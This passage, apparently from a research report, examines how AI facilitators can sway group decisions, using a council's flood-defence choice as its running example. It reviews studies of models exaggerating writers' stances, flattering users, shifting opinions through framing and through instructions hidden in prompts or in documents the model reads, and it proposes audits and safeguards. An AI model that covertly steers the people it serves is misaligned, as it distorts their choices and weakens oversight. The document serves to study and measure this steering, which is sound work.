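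The increase in confidence was largest for people who had sounded least sure. Writers near the bottom of the range gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. In a council meeting, one member might say "I suppose habitat might deserve about 70", while another, who has studied the marsh for years, says 70 without hesitating. After a model tidies up both statements, they may sound equally certain. The model would have reported both numbers correctly, but the other councillors would have lost a good reason to treat the first number as provisional.

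Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that when a careful facilitator asks people, "Have I got that right?", a "yes" is weak evidence that the facilitator has understood them. Writers in the study had just written their own paragraph and had instructions to correct the AI's, yet they changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Most writers also said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

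Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. The researchers then had the model write several versions and used software to pick the one closest to the writer's probable stance. This cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. People seem to like some of the qualities that distort their views, which gives developers little commercial reason to remove them.

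This kind of exaggeration makes both supporters and opponents sound more extreme, so it doesn't necessarily favour one option. The shifts Tsirtsis and colleagues found are more worrying for a council because they tend to go in one direction on a given topic.

### How a small shift can grow

A single reworded comment may move an opinion very little, but people respond to what they hear, and the facilitator then rewords their responses. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a version of a standard model of social influence, in which each person's opinion at the next step is

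$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t))$$

Here $x_i(0)$ is person $i$'s initial opinion, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_i$ is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that opinion. $W_{ij}$ is how much attention they pay to person $j$, and $f$ is what the AI does to an opinion on its way from one person to another. In the simplest case,

$$f(x) = m x + (1-m)\nu$$

The AI pulls every opinion towards a fixed point $\nu$, and pulls harder when $m$ is lower. It leaves an opinion already at $\nu$ unchanged.

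Suppose everyone starts at 0.50, so there is no disagreement to resolve. Let stubbornness be 0.3, $m$ be 0.9 and $\nu$ be 0.8. The first restatement reads as 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. People then give 30% weight to their original view and 70% to what they heard, which brings them to 0.521. The AI then restates 0.521, and the cycle repeats.

| Round | Opinion people hold | How it reads after the AI restates it |
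|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 0.551 | 0.576 |
| Eventually | 0.557 | 0.581 |

Opinions settle at 0.557, so the final shift is nearly twice the 0.03 of a single restatement. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the group, the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

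With the numbers above, this is 0.7 / 0.37 = 1.89. Opinions shift less when people are more stubborn. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, they settle at 0.527, a smaller shift than the one in the first restatement. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, Tsirtsis and colleagues found final shifts up to 8.9 times as large as the average initial shift.

A short meeting may end well short of the final value. In this example, one round produces 37% of the eventual shift and three rounds produce 75%, so the number of rounds could decide what the council builds. Suppose every councillor wants to give habitat 70 points, just below the break-even of 72.5. They would object if the facilitator wrote down 73. But councillors also judge how much their colleagues care from the reasons those colleagues give, and the facilitator's rewording might make the reasons sound like those of people who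 would give 73. With the same stubbornness and $m$, and a pull towards 100 points, the councillors would be at 72.1 after one round and build the wall, but at 73.4 after two rounds and build the wetland.

The model makes strong assumptions. In it, people average what they hear instead of weighing arguments. They hear each other only through the AI, which applies the same rule every time, and they never compare its version with what they said. In a council chamber, members also speak to each other directly. If half of what they heard came straight from their colleagues, opinions in the first example would settle at 0.531 instead of 0.557. Nobody has measured $\lambda$, $m$ or $\nu$ in a facilitated meeting, so the model can show how a small bias could grow, but not how much it does in practice.

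### Questions without an argument

A facilitator that only asks questions writes no summary that it could distort. In *Beyond argumentation*, Enríquez (2025) tested such a facilitator in two experiments with 5,000 people on deliberation.io, a platform built for research on public discussion. The AI held a "Socratic" dialogue, prompting people to spell out the arguments for their position. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), it introduced no outside information.

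People with extreme positions became more moderate. In the first experiment, their views on gun rules related to mental health moderated more than those of people who wrote alone or used an AI for other purposes. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, and the effect was largest for abortion. Participants also gave more money across party lines. The conversations suggest that their views shifted because they considered other perspectives more, rather than because their arguments improved. Only some of the effects lasted a month.

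Many people would welcome this moderation, and it may well count as help, but it can also change which option a group chooses. For example, the three councillors' 60, 70 and 95 points for habitat average 75, enough for the wetland to win. If a few good questions brought only the third councillor down, to 87, the average would be 72.3 and the wall would win. The facilitator would have treated everyone alike, but only the councillor furthest from the rest would have changed their score. That councillor might not object, since Enríquez found that people felt just as much in control after the Socratic dialogue as in the other conditions.

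There is also good evidence that questioning needn't push people in a particular direction. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), people spent seven minutes with an AI before discussing a policy in groups of three. The AI's instructions were to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences and help people separate what they knew from what they assumed. Others reflected alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. The experiment had 391 groups and covered facial recognition, Medicaid work requirements and public broadcasting.

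During the reflection stage, 30% of people who used the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the group discussion, the average total change was almost the same in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 on a seven-point scale), and its direction didn't differ either. The AI seems to have sped up changes that discussion would have produced anyway. The groups that had used it also scored higher on the researchers' measure of discussion quality.

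Li and colleagues conclude that their AI didn't systematically steer people. The similar direction of change in the two groups supports this better than the similar amount, because groups can move equally far in opposite directions. However, everyone talked to other people before the final measurement, which could have diluted an effect of the AI. A council that set its weights immediately after the AI conversation would not have that protection.

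A model given no side to argue can behave quite differently from one instructed to be neutral. In Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues' *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people either discussed feminism aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes or recorded their own views without an AI. Some conversations used a model with an assigned position, while others used one given only a topic and instructions to keep the conversation going. The model without an assigned position also shifted people's opinions, in a pro-feminist direction.

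Its leaning could have come through in its questions, among other ways. When Frantzi and colleagues coded the conversations, they counted questions that take a premise for granted as one of the model's techniques. "What would the town lose if the marsh disappeared?" is a fair question, but a council that isn't also asked about flooded homes hears only one side of the argument. The model, the topic and the use of speech all differed from those in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the instructions may not explain the different results. Still, leaving a position out of a model's instructions clearly isn't enough to make it neutral.

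### Facts and frames

Research on persuasion is relevant because facilitators also answer questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. For GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

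Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point of persuasion, and appeals to a person's moral values worked worse than telling the model to be persuasive. The best strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These models were instructed to persuade, so a facilitator should have a smaller effect. But *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that models with no such instructions also shift people's views. A facilitator that gave six facts about the marsh and two about the wall could influence a council while answering every question accurately.

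The task closest to weighting values is in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). Participants played a mayor dividing a city's remaining funds between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They drafted a budget, got feedback from a model, discussed it with the model and then made a final division. Some models had hidden instructions to favour liberal or conservative positions. After talking with the liberal model, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 percentage points on average and raised education by 5.0. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education by 5.7 points and raised veterans' funding by 5.5.

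The biased and neutral models used much the same persuasion techniques but framed the issues differently, with the conservative model emphasising security more and the liberal one fairness. Because the experiment used an old model and biased it deliberately, the size of the shift is weak evidence of how much an ordinary facilitator would sway people today. The experiment does show that people will change how they divide money after hearing which considerations to emphasise.

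In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the facts the same and varied only the values a chatbot appealed to. On average, the 336 participants changed their preferred level of US defence spending in the direction of the framing. But over half of the liberals who talked with the chatbot favouring higher spending resisted it, and some moved further the other way. The study was small and exploratory, and it lost about a third of the people it recruited. If the pattern is real, a framing that obviously conflicts with someone's values can backfire, and one that sounds reasonable to everybody is riskier.

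### Did people notice?

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 54% of people who talked with a biased model recognised its bias, but they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This comparison is weak evidence because the samples were small and the people who noticed the bias may have differed in other ways. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) seems to conflict with it, reporting that people rated a model less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. However, people may still be influenced by a model they rate as unpersuasive.

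People may be less likely to notice an AI's influence when it comes through suggested text rather than conversation. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team, with more than 2,500 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty, some with an AI that finished their sentences in favour of one side. Those with the biased AI ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, including people who had rejected every suggestion. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

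A councillor typing reasons into a shared map would be in much the same position if the software offered to complete them. The record would show only the councillor's words, so nobody checking it later could see that the software had suggested anything.

People's satisfaction with a conversation is also a poor warning sign that an AI is swaying their opinions. Frantzi and colleagues found flattery or excessive accommodation in nearly all the conversations they studied. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved.

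### Instructions that the group hasn't seen

The company or official who sets up an AI facilitator usually writes its instructions. Fisher and colleagues' hidden instructions were blatant, but an instruction can also favour one side without mentioning the topic being discussed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found an example on the social network X, where a button labelled "Explain this post" prompts the language model Grok to give background on a post. They took 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and ran each through Grok five times using X's published instructions. Each answer had three points, for a total of 1,170. Another language model judged which side each point supported.

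Of the points made about posts supporting abortion rights, 35% backed the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion, most backed the post and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers to the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion post than one supporting abortion rights, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Most of the bias came from the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Adding it to the other three widened the gap by 20 points. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

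That guideline doesn't mention abortion, and X may not have intended this result. A likely explanation is that a model told to challenge the mainstream has to classify one view as mainstream, and then helps the other more. The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016, and tested a reproduction of the feature rather than the live button. But it compared the same posts with and without one sentence, which is strong evidence of that sentence's effect.

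A council could easily end up with something similar. An official who wants a lively meeting might tell the facilitator to "question conventional engineering assumptions". That sounds like good practice, but it would probably put the wall at a disadvantage. Instructions can also be hidden in a document the model reads, such as a consultant's report. Wise and colleagues used this kind of hidden instruction to slant their chatbots.

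Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act is unlikely to cover biases like these. For example, the Act classifies systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, but a tool for explaining or improving posts has no such stated purpose.

### The same facilitator in every meeting

Human facilitators have leanings too, and those leanings seem to have mattered a great deal in São Tomé. But thousands of groups may have the same AI facilitator.

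Suppose 100 councils face a choice like the flood decision. Each facilitator shifts habitat's points by a typical amount $\sigma$, up or down, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two facilitators' shifts. The typical size of the average shift across $K$ councils is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 5 points and the facilitators are independent, the average shift is typically 0.5 points. Some towns build a wetland they would otherwise have rejected, others do the reverse, and the total barely changes. If all 100 use one model with the same bias, $\rho$ is 1 and the average shift stays at 5 points. Many of the close decisions then go the same way.

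Human facilitators aren't fully independent, because they share training and professional habits, such as the preference for agreement that Spada and Vreeland suspected. Their biases therefore only partly cancel out. If those biases had a correlation of 0.1, the average shift would typically be 1.65 points, a third of the shift from a single shared model.

Using models from several companies might help less than one would hope. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across model families, possibly because the models learned from much the same internet text. Röttger and colleagues compared Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT and found no case where two of them distorted people's writing in significantly opposite directions.

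This averaging doesn't protect an individual council. A town whose facilitator dislikes marshes isn't helped by a neighboring town's facilitator who loves them. The difference matters to people who care about the combined result, such as a national government trying to stop the loss of wetlands, or people trying to protect the birds in every town.

A good reply to this argument is that a shared model is also much easier to test and correct. Tsirtsis and colleagues reran Grok with one sentence removed from X's instructions, which nobody could do with a human facilitator's training. Deleting that sentence for good would fix the problem for every user at once. Retraining a hundred human facilitators would take far longer, and no one could be sure it had worked.

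How far the reply holds depends on where the bias comes from. A bad instruction is easy to remove if outsiders can read it, as they could here because the instructions were public. A leaning from the model's training is harder to remove (Röttger and colleagues' correction only partly worked), and correcting it can make the product less popular. The result may not last, either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, although apparently only their later training was different, so a model that passed a test might behave differently after an update.

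The test also has to cover the question the group is deciding. The results on atheism show that a model's stated views are a poor guide to how it rewords text, and finding no bias on abortion doesn't show that the model is unbiased on floods. A company that runs one facilitator in hundreds of meetings could afford these checks and would have the records to do them. A council paying for a single meeting could not, so it should ask to see the model's instructions and test results before agreeing to use it.

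## How can steering be told apart from help, and measured?

In a facilitator's test results, a shift in the council's weights isn't necessarily a fault, because changing people's minds is part of the facilitator's job. Suppose a council gives habitat 70 points at the start of a meeting and 80 at the end, then builds the wetland. In one version of the meeting, the facilitator asked a quiet councillor for her view, and she pointed out that the marsh protects the town's drinking water. In another, the facilitator said "you might say 90, for instance". Most people would call only the first version help, even though the scores are the same in both.

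*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation on the grounds that persuasion can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate. That distinction fits these two meetings, but to apply it to hundreds of meetings, we would have to work out why each councillor changed a number, and the councillors may not know themselves. Checking results against a standard is easier. Four standards seem plausible, though each gets some cases wrong.

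### No change from an unfacilitated group

One option is to require that a group reach the same decision it would have reached without a facilitator. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a general version of this for AI systems, called bounded influence. This means comparing how people's preferences develop when they use a system with how they would develop under some baseline, and limiting both the total gap and how fast it can grow. Where researchers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare choices instead.

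The AI facilitators in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues would fail this test, even though they gave the kind of help a group would want. They helped many more groups agree on the right candidate. Groups with the shared facilitator also brought up more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, an average of 2.3 versus 1.7 in groups without a facilitator.

A facilitator can also pass without helping the group. In the city task that Alsobay and colleagues used, most groups without a facilitator picked the wrong city, so matching their results doesn't show that a facilitator helped. *Constructive Alignment* allows for other baselines, such as a human tutor when the system is used for teaching. A well-trained human facilitator might be a better baseline for a council, but the result would then depend heavily on which human the auditor chooses.

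### The same result with any facilitator

If the result depends on who ran the meeting, something other than the council's values helped decide it. Checking for this doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is a big advantage when the question is how much weight to give habitat.

However, facilitators who all lean the same way would pass a test that only compares them with each other. In an experiment with six AI models, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how the models shifted people's opinions. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, call this encouraging. The result does suggest that switching models wouldn't change much, but we would see the same result if all six shared a leaning.

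A good facilitator could also fail. If nine facilitators let the loudest councillor dominate and a tenth doesn't, the tenth will get different results.

### Agreement with informed deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues' experiment was part of DeliberationBench, which compares an AI system's influence with that of a deliberative poll, the format used in Tanzania. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people give their opinions before and after an organised discussion. James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. The comparison is appealing because people only have to agree that the poll is a legitimate way to change opinion, not on which way opinion should change.

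The researchers took 65 proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants. Twenty-nine of the proposals are about voting, climate and energy, taxes or benefits, and 36 are about how AI chatbots should behave. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while a control group talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

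In the policy conversations, the models were told only not to reveal their name or maker, so the experiment measured their ordinary influence rather than deliberate persuasion. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Some of this change is probably noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice.

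The main analysis reduces that noise by comparing the average change on each proposal with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the match seems to come from discussing the topic, not just from using a chatbot or answering the survey twice.

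But the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The polls had narrowed the average gap between them by 0.31 points, while the gap after the AI conversations was about the same as before (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that people met their opponents in the polls but not in the chatbot conversations. That difference also limits what we can learn from the results about facilitators, which influence a group partly by deciding whose views the others hear.

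### What the association leaves open

Even a perfect correlation would not show that a model influences people in the same way as deliberation. Here is an invented example with three proposals:

| Proposal | Change after deliberation | Change after talking to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1.0 |
| C | +0.5 | +2.0 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because the model's change is always one point plus twice the change from deliberation. But the model raised support for B, which deliberation did not change, and moved opinion on C four times as far as deliberation did. A correlation can't detect a shift that is the same for every proposal, like the drift towards "in favour" that Tsirtsis and colleagues found when Gemma reworded people's posts. An auditor should therefore compare the sizes of the changes as well as their pattern.

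The correlation is also calculated across a whole set of proposals, so a model could match the polls on most topics and still push people the wrong way on floods. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a model might move people in the right direction for bad reasons, such as faulty arguments or a one-sided account. They see a correlation of zero or below as a warning sign, but they don't think developers should aim for a correlation of one or train models to match the polls.

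### Are the polls a fair yardstick?

Political theorists disagree about how much authority these polls deserve. Mansbridge (2010), in *Deliberative Polling as the Gold Standard*, argues that they are the standard for judging other small citizen assemblies, largely because their organizers try harder to get a nearly random sample. Lafont (2025), in *Deliberative Polling*, calls the method promising but argues that its design trades off some goals against others, so a deliberate feature can also be a shortcoming. A random sample, for instance, doesn't settle which facts go into the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose those facts from a completely neutral position.

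DeliberationBench also relies on the assumption that another random sample of people would have changed their minds in roughly the same way.

The chatbot proposals are the weakest part of the benchmark. They come from a 2023 forum on which Stanford worked with Meta, the maker of Llama. According to Democracy Technologies, this was the first deliberative poll a private company initiated to collect opinions relevant to its own products, though Stanford ran it. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* says the groups met on an AI-assisted platform that moderated their discussions. So for at least 36 of the 65 proposals, DeliberationBench compares AI influence with discussions moderated by software.

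That doesn't show that the forum's results were slanted, and the association also held for the political proposals. But some of the chatbot proposals have commercial consequences. One is about whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their experience without informing them. Hewitt and colleagues say that a difference from the polls may be especially concerning if it benefits the model's maker. An independent yardstick would be most valuable for questions like this one.

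A well-facilitated council can also reach a different result from a good poll. Suppose the town's residents moved towards the wall when polled, but their briefing materials left out the drinking water. A facilitator who got a councillor to mention it might move the council towards the wetland, and so fail the comparison despite having helped. Few councils will also have a poll on their own decision to compare with.

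### Endorsement after disclosure

Auditors could instead tell participants how the facilitator influenced them and ask whether they still stand by the result. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people care about what changes their preferences, as well as where they end up, which is a reason to ask. It also argues that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening. If so, participants must accept the influence, not just be informed of it.

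But the people giving this verdict are the ones whose views have moved, and people can be willing to defend views they didn't hold. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse some of people's answers on a paper survey about moral questions. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original position. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick during a Swedish general election to alter people's answers and put them in the opposing political camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

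Those participants gave their reasons without knowing about the trick, so the experiments don't directly test whether people would endorse their answers after learning of it. Mor Naaman's autocomplete experiments come closer. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that warning people about the AI's bias, before or after they used it, did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. A council steered from 70 points to 80 might hear exactly how it happened and still find 80 reasonable. General satisfaction is an even weaker guide, since many people in the charity experiments preferred facilitators that may have been steering them.

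This standard can also count help as steering. A councillor might lower her habitat weight from 95 to 87 after answering some fair questions, then learn that such questions tend to moderate people with extreme views. She could feel tricked and reject a change she had good reasons to make.

### Turning the standards into measurements

Since each standard misses different things, an audit should use more than one. The basic design is to give many groups the same practice decision and randomly assign each group to a condition, which could be the AI, a trained human or no facilitator. Alsobay and colleagues' experiment is a good model because it included both human-facilitated and unfacilitated groups and analysed whole groups, although its human facilitators were untrained.

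An auditor can then compare how much weight each criterion gets and how often each option wins in each arm. The average differences between arms give the size and direction of the shift. Comparing the AI's groups with groups that have no facilitator shows the AI's total influence, and comparing them with groups led by trained humans shows how unusual that influence is.

With many different facilitators, the auditor can also estimate how much of the variation between groups comes from the facilitator:

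$$\text{share} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of a facilitator's shift, and $\sigma_g$ is how much groups with the same facilitator typically differ. If facilitators shift habitat by 5 points and groups differ by 15, the share is 25 / 250, or 10%. Even so, a 5-point shift was enough to change what the council built. In São Tomé, the leader's share was over a third on many questions. This measure doesn't work for a single AI model, because a bias that is the same in every group explains none of the variation between them.

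In a third kind of test, the auditor randomly assigns groups to the original process or to a version that reverses the order of the criteria, or that says "homes left to flood" instead of "homes protected", and then compares the groups' weights. This avoids most of the argument about baselines. Learning that the marsh protects the drinking water is a reason to give habitat more weight, but hearing about habitat before cost isn't, so a difference between the two orders would be hard to defend as help.

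Auditors can also replay a recorded discussion to an AI facilitator many times, changing only the order of the options, and compare its summaries. This is cheap and needs no new participants, but it can't show how people would have reacted to each summary. A facilitator that favours the wetland in every order would pass this test, so reruns can't replace a comparison with other facilitators.

### How many groups does an audit need?

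For a comparison between two arms, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of groups per arm, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the groups' results within an arm, and $\delta$ is the shift that the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size $\delta$.

Assume that groups' points for habitat have a standard deviation of 15, and that a shift of 5 points matters. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 25 = 141.1, so the audit needs 142 groups in each arm. The 15 is only an assumption, and an auditor should run a small pilot to check it. Other choices change the answer a lot:

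| Aim | Groups per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point shift in one criterion | 142 |
| Detect a 2.5-point shift | 565 |
| Test three criteria, with a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 5% overall | 189 |
| Detect a 5-point shift, adjusting for weights that groups gave beforehand | 91 |

The 2.5-point shift matters because a council that gives habitat 75 points is only 2.5 points above the break-even. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.6 between groups' average weights before and after the discussion, so adjusting for the earlier weights removes 36% of the unexplained variance. Asking people for private weights before the meeting could therefore reduce the number of groups an auditor needs by about a third.

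These are numbers of groups, so with councils of five, 142 groups means 710 participants per arm. An auditor who recruited only 142 people per arm would have 28 groups and could reliably detect only shifts of about 11 points or more.

Parisi and colleagues had about 75 groups per arm for each charity. If the same spread of 15 points applied, they had only a 53% chance of detecting a 5-point shift, and could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 points or more. They could study agreement more easily because each group worked under all three conditions and could be compared with itself. When a sample is too small for the effect, a null result is only weak evidence that there was no shift, and any shift that reaches significance is likely to be an overestimate.

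### What a single council can find out

A council that decides once has a sample of one. Suppose it knew that similar councils without a facilitator give habitat 70 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. Its own 80 points would still be unremarkable, because about a quarter of those councils would give 80 or more. The council couldn't tell whether the facilitator had added 10 points or its members cared more about marshes. Splitting the council in two and giving each half a different facilitator wouldn't help much, since the halves could easily differ by 10 points anyway.

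It can detect specific mistakes, such as a summary that assigns one member's number to the wrong criterion, provided people wrote down their own numbers. If it has a transcript and access to the model, it can also check whether the summaries change when the options appear in a different order.

The council can also work out how large a shift would have changed its decision. If it settled on 75 points for habitat, a push of just over 2.5 points from the facilitator could have changed the decision, and nobody in the room could have detected it. If it settled on 95, the facilitator would have had to add more than 22 points for the wetland to win.

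## Which safeguards against facilitator influence have worked?

A single council can't tell whether its facilitator moved its weights by a few points, so it has to rely on safeguards that have worked for other groups. Few safeguards have passed a direct test. Warnings, training and instructions to be neutral have had mixed results, and the evidence for most measures recommended for AI facilitators is indirect.

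| Safeguard | Influence addressed | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking without an example number | Anchoring | Halfway rents were lower than after high anchors | Tested and effective, on value functions |
| Trained moderators and private final answers | Moderators' opinions | No pull detected in Tanzania | Tested and effective, as a package |
| Sensitivity check | Unnoticed near ties | Follows from the arithmetic | Reliable for the inputs it varies |
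| Automated moderation | A human moderator's leanings | No overall difference among 671 Finns | Somewhat reassuring |
| Counter-anchors | Anchoring | Answers fell between the high and low groups | Mixed |
| Training | Splitting bias | Most students avoided the bias, but few residents did | Mixed |
| Bias warnings | Persuasion by AI | 28% less persuasion in one study, no effect in another | Mixed |
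| Neutral instructions | A model's leanings | One neutral AI showed no steering, but other models added a slant | Mixed |
| Participants' corrections | Distorted summaries | Writers changed 23% of AI paragraphs | Weak |
| Disclosing that the facilitator is an AI | Covertness | Charity groups knew, and may have shifted anyway | Weak as protection |
| Published instructions and logs | Hidden instructions | An audit traced a bias to one sentence | Tested for finding bias, not preventing it |
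| Several weighting methods | Distortions in one method | Use in a gas company's planning | Recommended, indirect evidence |
| Private weights before discussion | Group pressure and misreporting | Experiments that used them without testing them | Recommended, indirect evidence |
| Second model, human co-facilitator, or hidden scores | Errors and deliberate steering | Related experiments | Recommended, indirect evidence |

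### Checking the weights

People can distrust a weighted model even when nobody is steering them. Hobbs and Horn (1997), in *Building Public Confidence in Energy Planning*, warn that the usual way of applying such models can make people feel manipulated by a "black box". For planning at the gas company BC Gas, they developed an approach that uses several methods and reconciles the results.

Suppose a councillor gives habitat 70 points but later asks for 800 homes in exchange, and the contradiction changes which option wins. The facilitator can show her both answers and ask which one she would defend, rather than average them. She may realise that she was thinking about marshes in general the first time, or that she hadn't pictured how many homes 800 is.

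Like other consistency checks, comparing two answers misses any distortion that affects both. The facilitator can also steer how councillors reconcile them, because "Didn't you say 70 earlier?" and "So it's worth 800 homes to you?" push in opposite directions. Having councillors reconcile their own answers in writing is probably safer. Hobbs and Horn aimed for public confidence, which a steered group can also have.

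Training has been less dependable, since nearly all the local residents in Hämäläinen and Alaja's study still showed the splitting bias after being trained. So a facilitator who has explained the bias to a council still needs to compare the weight the council gives habitat as a whole with the combined weight it gives the parts.

### Private weights before discussion

Many practitioners have people write down their own judgments before the group talks. This stops the first speaker's judgment from becoming everyone's starting point. It is less clear whether it protects people from a facilitator's influence later in the meeting.

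In the charity experiments, everyone privately decided how to split the money before chatting, and the groups with AI facilitators still seem to have shifted. Participants using the Habermas Machine also wrote down their opinions first, and many changed their minds. None of these experiments had groups that skipped the private step, so the shifts might have been larger without it. But people can clearly still change their answers after writing them down, and a council wouldn't want to prevent that, since members should be able to learn from each other.

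*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a design that researchers could adapt to test this. In one of its experiments, people classify images in a simulated medical diagnosis, first alone and then with a biased AI's advice, to see whether working alone first stops them from copying the AI's errors. To adapt this for weights, half the groups could write down their points before meeting the facilitator, and the other half could start with the discussion. Every group would then hear the same slanted example.

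Private weights are more certain to help as a record for catching mistakes in a summary. Collecting them again at the end also prevents the facilitator from misreporting the group's final views and makes it easier for people to disagree with the rest of the group.

### A sensitivity check on the flood decision

Suppose five councillors give habitat 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, with cost still at 75 and homes at 100. The mean for habitat is 70, so the wall scores 150 points and the wetland 147.5. Using their own weights, three councillors prefer the wall and two prefer the wetland.

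The wall's lead depends on the points for cost ($c$), homes ($h$) and habitat ($b$):

$$\text{lead} = 0.3c + 0.5h - b = 22.5 + 50 - 70 = 2.5$$

A sensitivity check asks how far each input would have to move, with everything else unchanged, to wipe out that lead.

| Input | Value used | Value that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Points for habitat | 70 | 72.5 |
| Points for cost | 75 | 66.7 |
| Homes the wetland protects | 400 | 425 |
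| Homes the wall protects | 900 | 875 |
| Cost of the wetland | £15 million | £14.67 million |

None of these changes is large. An error of about 2% in the wetland's estimated cost would be enough, and early estimates for building projects are rarely that accurate. A single absence could also have changed the result. If the councillor who gave 50 points had been absent, the mean would have been 75 and the wetland would have won. If the one who gave 60 had been absent instead, the two options would have tied.

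People's answers also vary from day to day. If each councillor's number would typically be 5 points higher or lower on another day, the mean of five would vary by about $5/\sqrt{5} = 2.2$ points and would be above 72.5 about 13% of the time. Averaging reduces this random variation, but not the effect of a facilitator's example that raises everybody's answer. Raising each answer by 2.5 points would be enough to change the winner.

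The facilitator should therefore tell the group that the result is nearly tied, not just that the wall won. The councillors could then get a better cost estimate, look for another option, or decide by open vote. They should agree beforehand what counts as a near tie, such as any lead under 5 points. Otherwise the facilitator could reopen the discussion when the wall leads by 2.5 points and close it when the wetland leads by the same amount.

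During the food-ranking meeting in Rome, Montibeller varied the weights on screen with the group and varied the uncertain impacts until the experts were satisfied that the ranking was robust. A fuller sensitivity analysis after the meeting informed the final report. Doing some of this analysis live helps people understand the model, but the facilitator chooses what to vary in front of them. A council could avoid that by agreeing on the checks in advance and seeing all the results before it decides.

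It could also work with the whole range of 50 to 90 points instead of the mean. *Preference Programming* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 2004) reviews methods that accept incomplete information like this. One option dominates another if it does at least as well under every permitted set of weights, and better under some. The flood wall dominates the low wall with a strip of marsh, which never gets more than 123 points. Neither the flood wall nor the wetland dominates the other, because the result ranges from a 22.5-point lead for the wall to a 17.5-point lead for the wetland.

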